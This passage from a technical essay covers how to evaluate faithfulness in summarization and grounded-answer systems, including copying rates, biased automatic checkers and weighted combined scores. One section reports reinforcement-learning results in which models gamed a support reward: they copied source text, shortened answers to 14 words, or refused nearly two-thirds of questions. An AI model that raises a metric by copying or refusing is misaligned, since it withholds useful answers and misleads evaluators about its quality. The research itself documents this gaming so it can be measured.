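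How fast support fell depended on the training data. Between the two extreme settings, it fell by about 3 points for every 10-point rise in MINT in this model, 4 in a model trained on the BBC summaries of XSum, and nearly 6 in two models trained on Multi-News. Support also differed widely between models at the same MINT. At 50%, the trend lines give 84.4% support for the CNN and Daily Mail model and 56.7% for the XSum model, although the XSum figure lies slightly outside the range that Dreyer and colleagues measured.

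That 28-point gap probably arose because almost 77% of XSum's reference summaries contain information missing from the article, so the model learned to add some too. Differences in copying can't explain the gap, because both figures are for the same amount of rewording.

### Checkers that reward copying

A curve is informative only if the measure of support doesn't reward copying. Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, tested automatic checkers on 16 summarization systems that people had rated. Density alone identified the more faithful of two systems 81% of the time, about as often as the DAE checker (80%). Among systems that were faithful and freely worded, DAE was right 38% of the time, worse than guessing.

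These checkers are old, but newer ones also accept copied sentences more readily. This preference is partly justified. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) used human labels on answers from retrieval systems and found errors in 1.9% of copied sentences and 12.2% of sentences the models worded themselves. Human judgments are therefore the safer choice for the curve, which will still slope upward because copied sentences contain fewer errors.

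### When one system is better on every measure

One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. In the example above, the control dominates the new system, because it copies the same amount and is more faithful. Neither the control nor the baseline dominates the other. The selector dominates ordinary training on Gigaword, since it copied less and scored 0.8 points higher on faithfulness, but that lead could easily be due to chance.

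Dominance also requires agreement on whether more or less copying is better. Less copying is worse when readers need the exact wording. Otherwise, it matters only if it makes the answer shorter, clearer or more direct, and researchers can measure those qualities directly. Holding copying equal between systems is therefore more useful than treating it as a score to minimize.

### Why a combined score hides the exchange

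Dreyer and colleagues also proposed a single score that averages faithfulness F and rewording A, with a weight φ on faithfulness:

score = (φF + A) / (φ + 1).

They set φ to 2 and acknowledged that no weight is correct in advance. The next table shows the formula applied to the worked example, where A is the percentage of words not copied.

| System | F | A | Score, φ = 1 | Score, φ = 2 | Score, φ = 3 |
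|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80 | 40 | 60.0 | 66.7 | 70.0 |
| New system | 88 | 20 | 54.0 | 65.3 | 71.0 |
| Control | 90 | 20 | 55.0 | 66.7 | 72.5 |

At φ = 2, the baseline and the control tie, although the baseline falls twice as far short of full faithfulness. The baseline ranks first at φ = 1 and last at φ = 3. In the CNN and Daily Mail results, the strong penalty scores highest at φ = 2 (74.7), although nearly a quarter of sentences lacked support under it. The setting with the most support scores 66.5 and would outscore the strong penalty only if φ were above about 3.4.

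Combining other measures doesn't necessarily help. In *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model had one of the highest combined scores for precision and recall because it reproduced the templates behind the reference explanations. The paper notes that the real test would be text that doesn't follow the templates. Software that has to choose between systems automatically needs a single number, but the weight should reflect how much an error harms the user, as in the decision rule for refusals.

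### Copying in current models

Recent studies measure copying more often than they control for it. *BLooP* (2026) describes a decoding method that makes a Llama model copy more of the source text in its news summaries and improves their faithfulness. The paper considers this a favorable trade-off because readability didn't suffer and the remaining new wording matched the reference summaries slightly better. Neither result shows whether a control system that copied as much would have been just as faithful.

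*Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used prompts to increase copying. One prompt allowed the model only to select and reorder source sentences, while another had it revise a draft until a score that included copying passed a threshold. With DeepSeek-V3, average faithfulness was 91.0 for the first prompt and 88.9 for the second, compared with 74.6 for an ordinary citation prompt. These scores are automatic, so they may favor copying. But running prompts like these at several thresholds could provide a control curve for a commercial model that outsiders can't retrain.

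Even a curve of this kind would not show some ways of raising support. Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with reinforcement learning to maximize the share of supported sentences, then tried two common safeguards. The table shows the results on ASQA. They counted a word as copied only if it was part of a matching run of at least five words.

| Training | Supported sentences | Copied words | Words per answer | Refusals | Answer coverage |
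|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward for support | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| Same, with a penalty for moving away from the original model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| Same, with a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

The reward alone led to more copying, a familiar problem, and to very short answers. The version in the third row copied about as much as the original model and had more support, so it would look like a real improvement in a comparison at equal copying, but it refused more than twice as often. The version in the last row did better than the original model on both support and copying, but it declined to answer almost two-thirds of the questions.

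Pham and colleagues then rewarded only supported sentences that the model had worded itself and that added something beyond the question. In all 20 combinations of four models and five question sets, the share of errors among the models' own sentences fell, by a median of 38%, while the number of supported ones rose by a median of 46%. On 250 ELI5 questions, human annotators found 24.8% of one trained model's sentences unsupported, compared with 33.2% before training.

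This falls just short of dominance, because Qwen3.5-9B's answer coverage on ASQA fell from 45.5% to 44.9% and the trained models refused less often even when the passages didn't contain the answer.

Counting errors only in the sentences a model words itself takes less work than producing a curve, because it needs no controls. Some effect of copying remains, since a close paraphrase counts as the model's own wording. In samples from two of the untrained models, the reward's checker accepted 91% of these sentences that were closest to the source and 75% of those least similar to it.

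A study of a grounded system should therefore publish these figures side by side for the system, its baseline and, where possible, a control that copies as much:

- the share of supported sentences, for the whole answer and for the sentences the model worded itself
- the copied share and density
- answer coverage and the number of words per answer
- the refusal rate, with false refusals listed separately
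- readers' ratings of fluency and perceived utility
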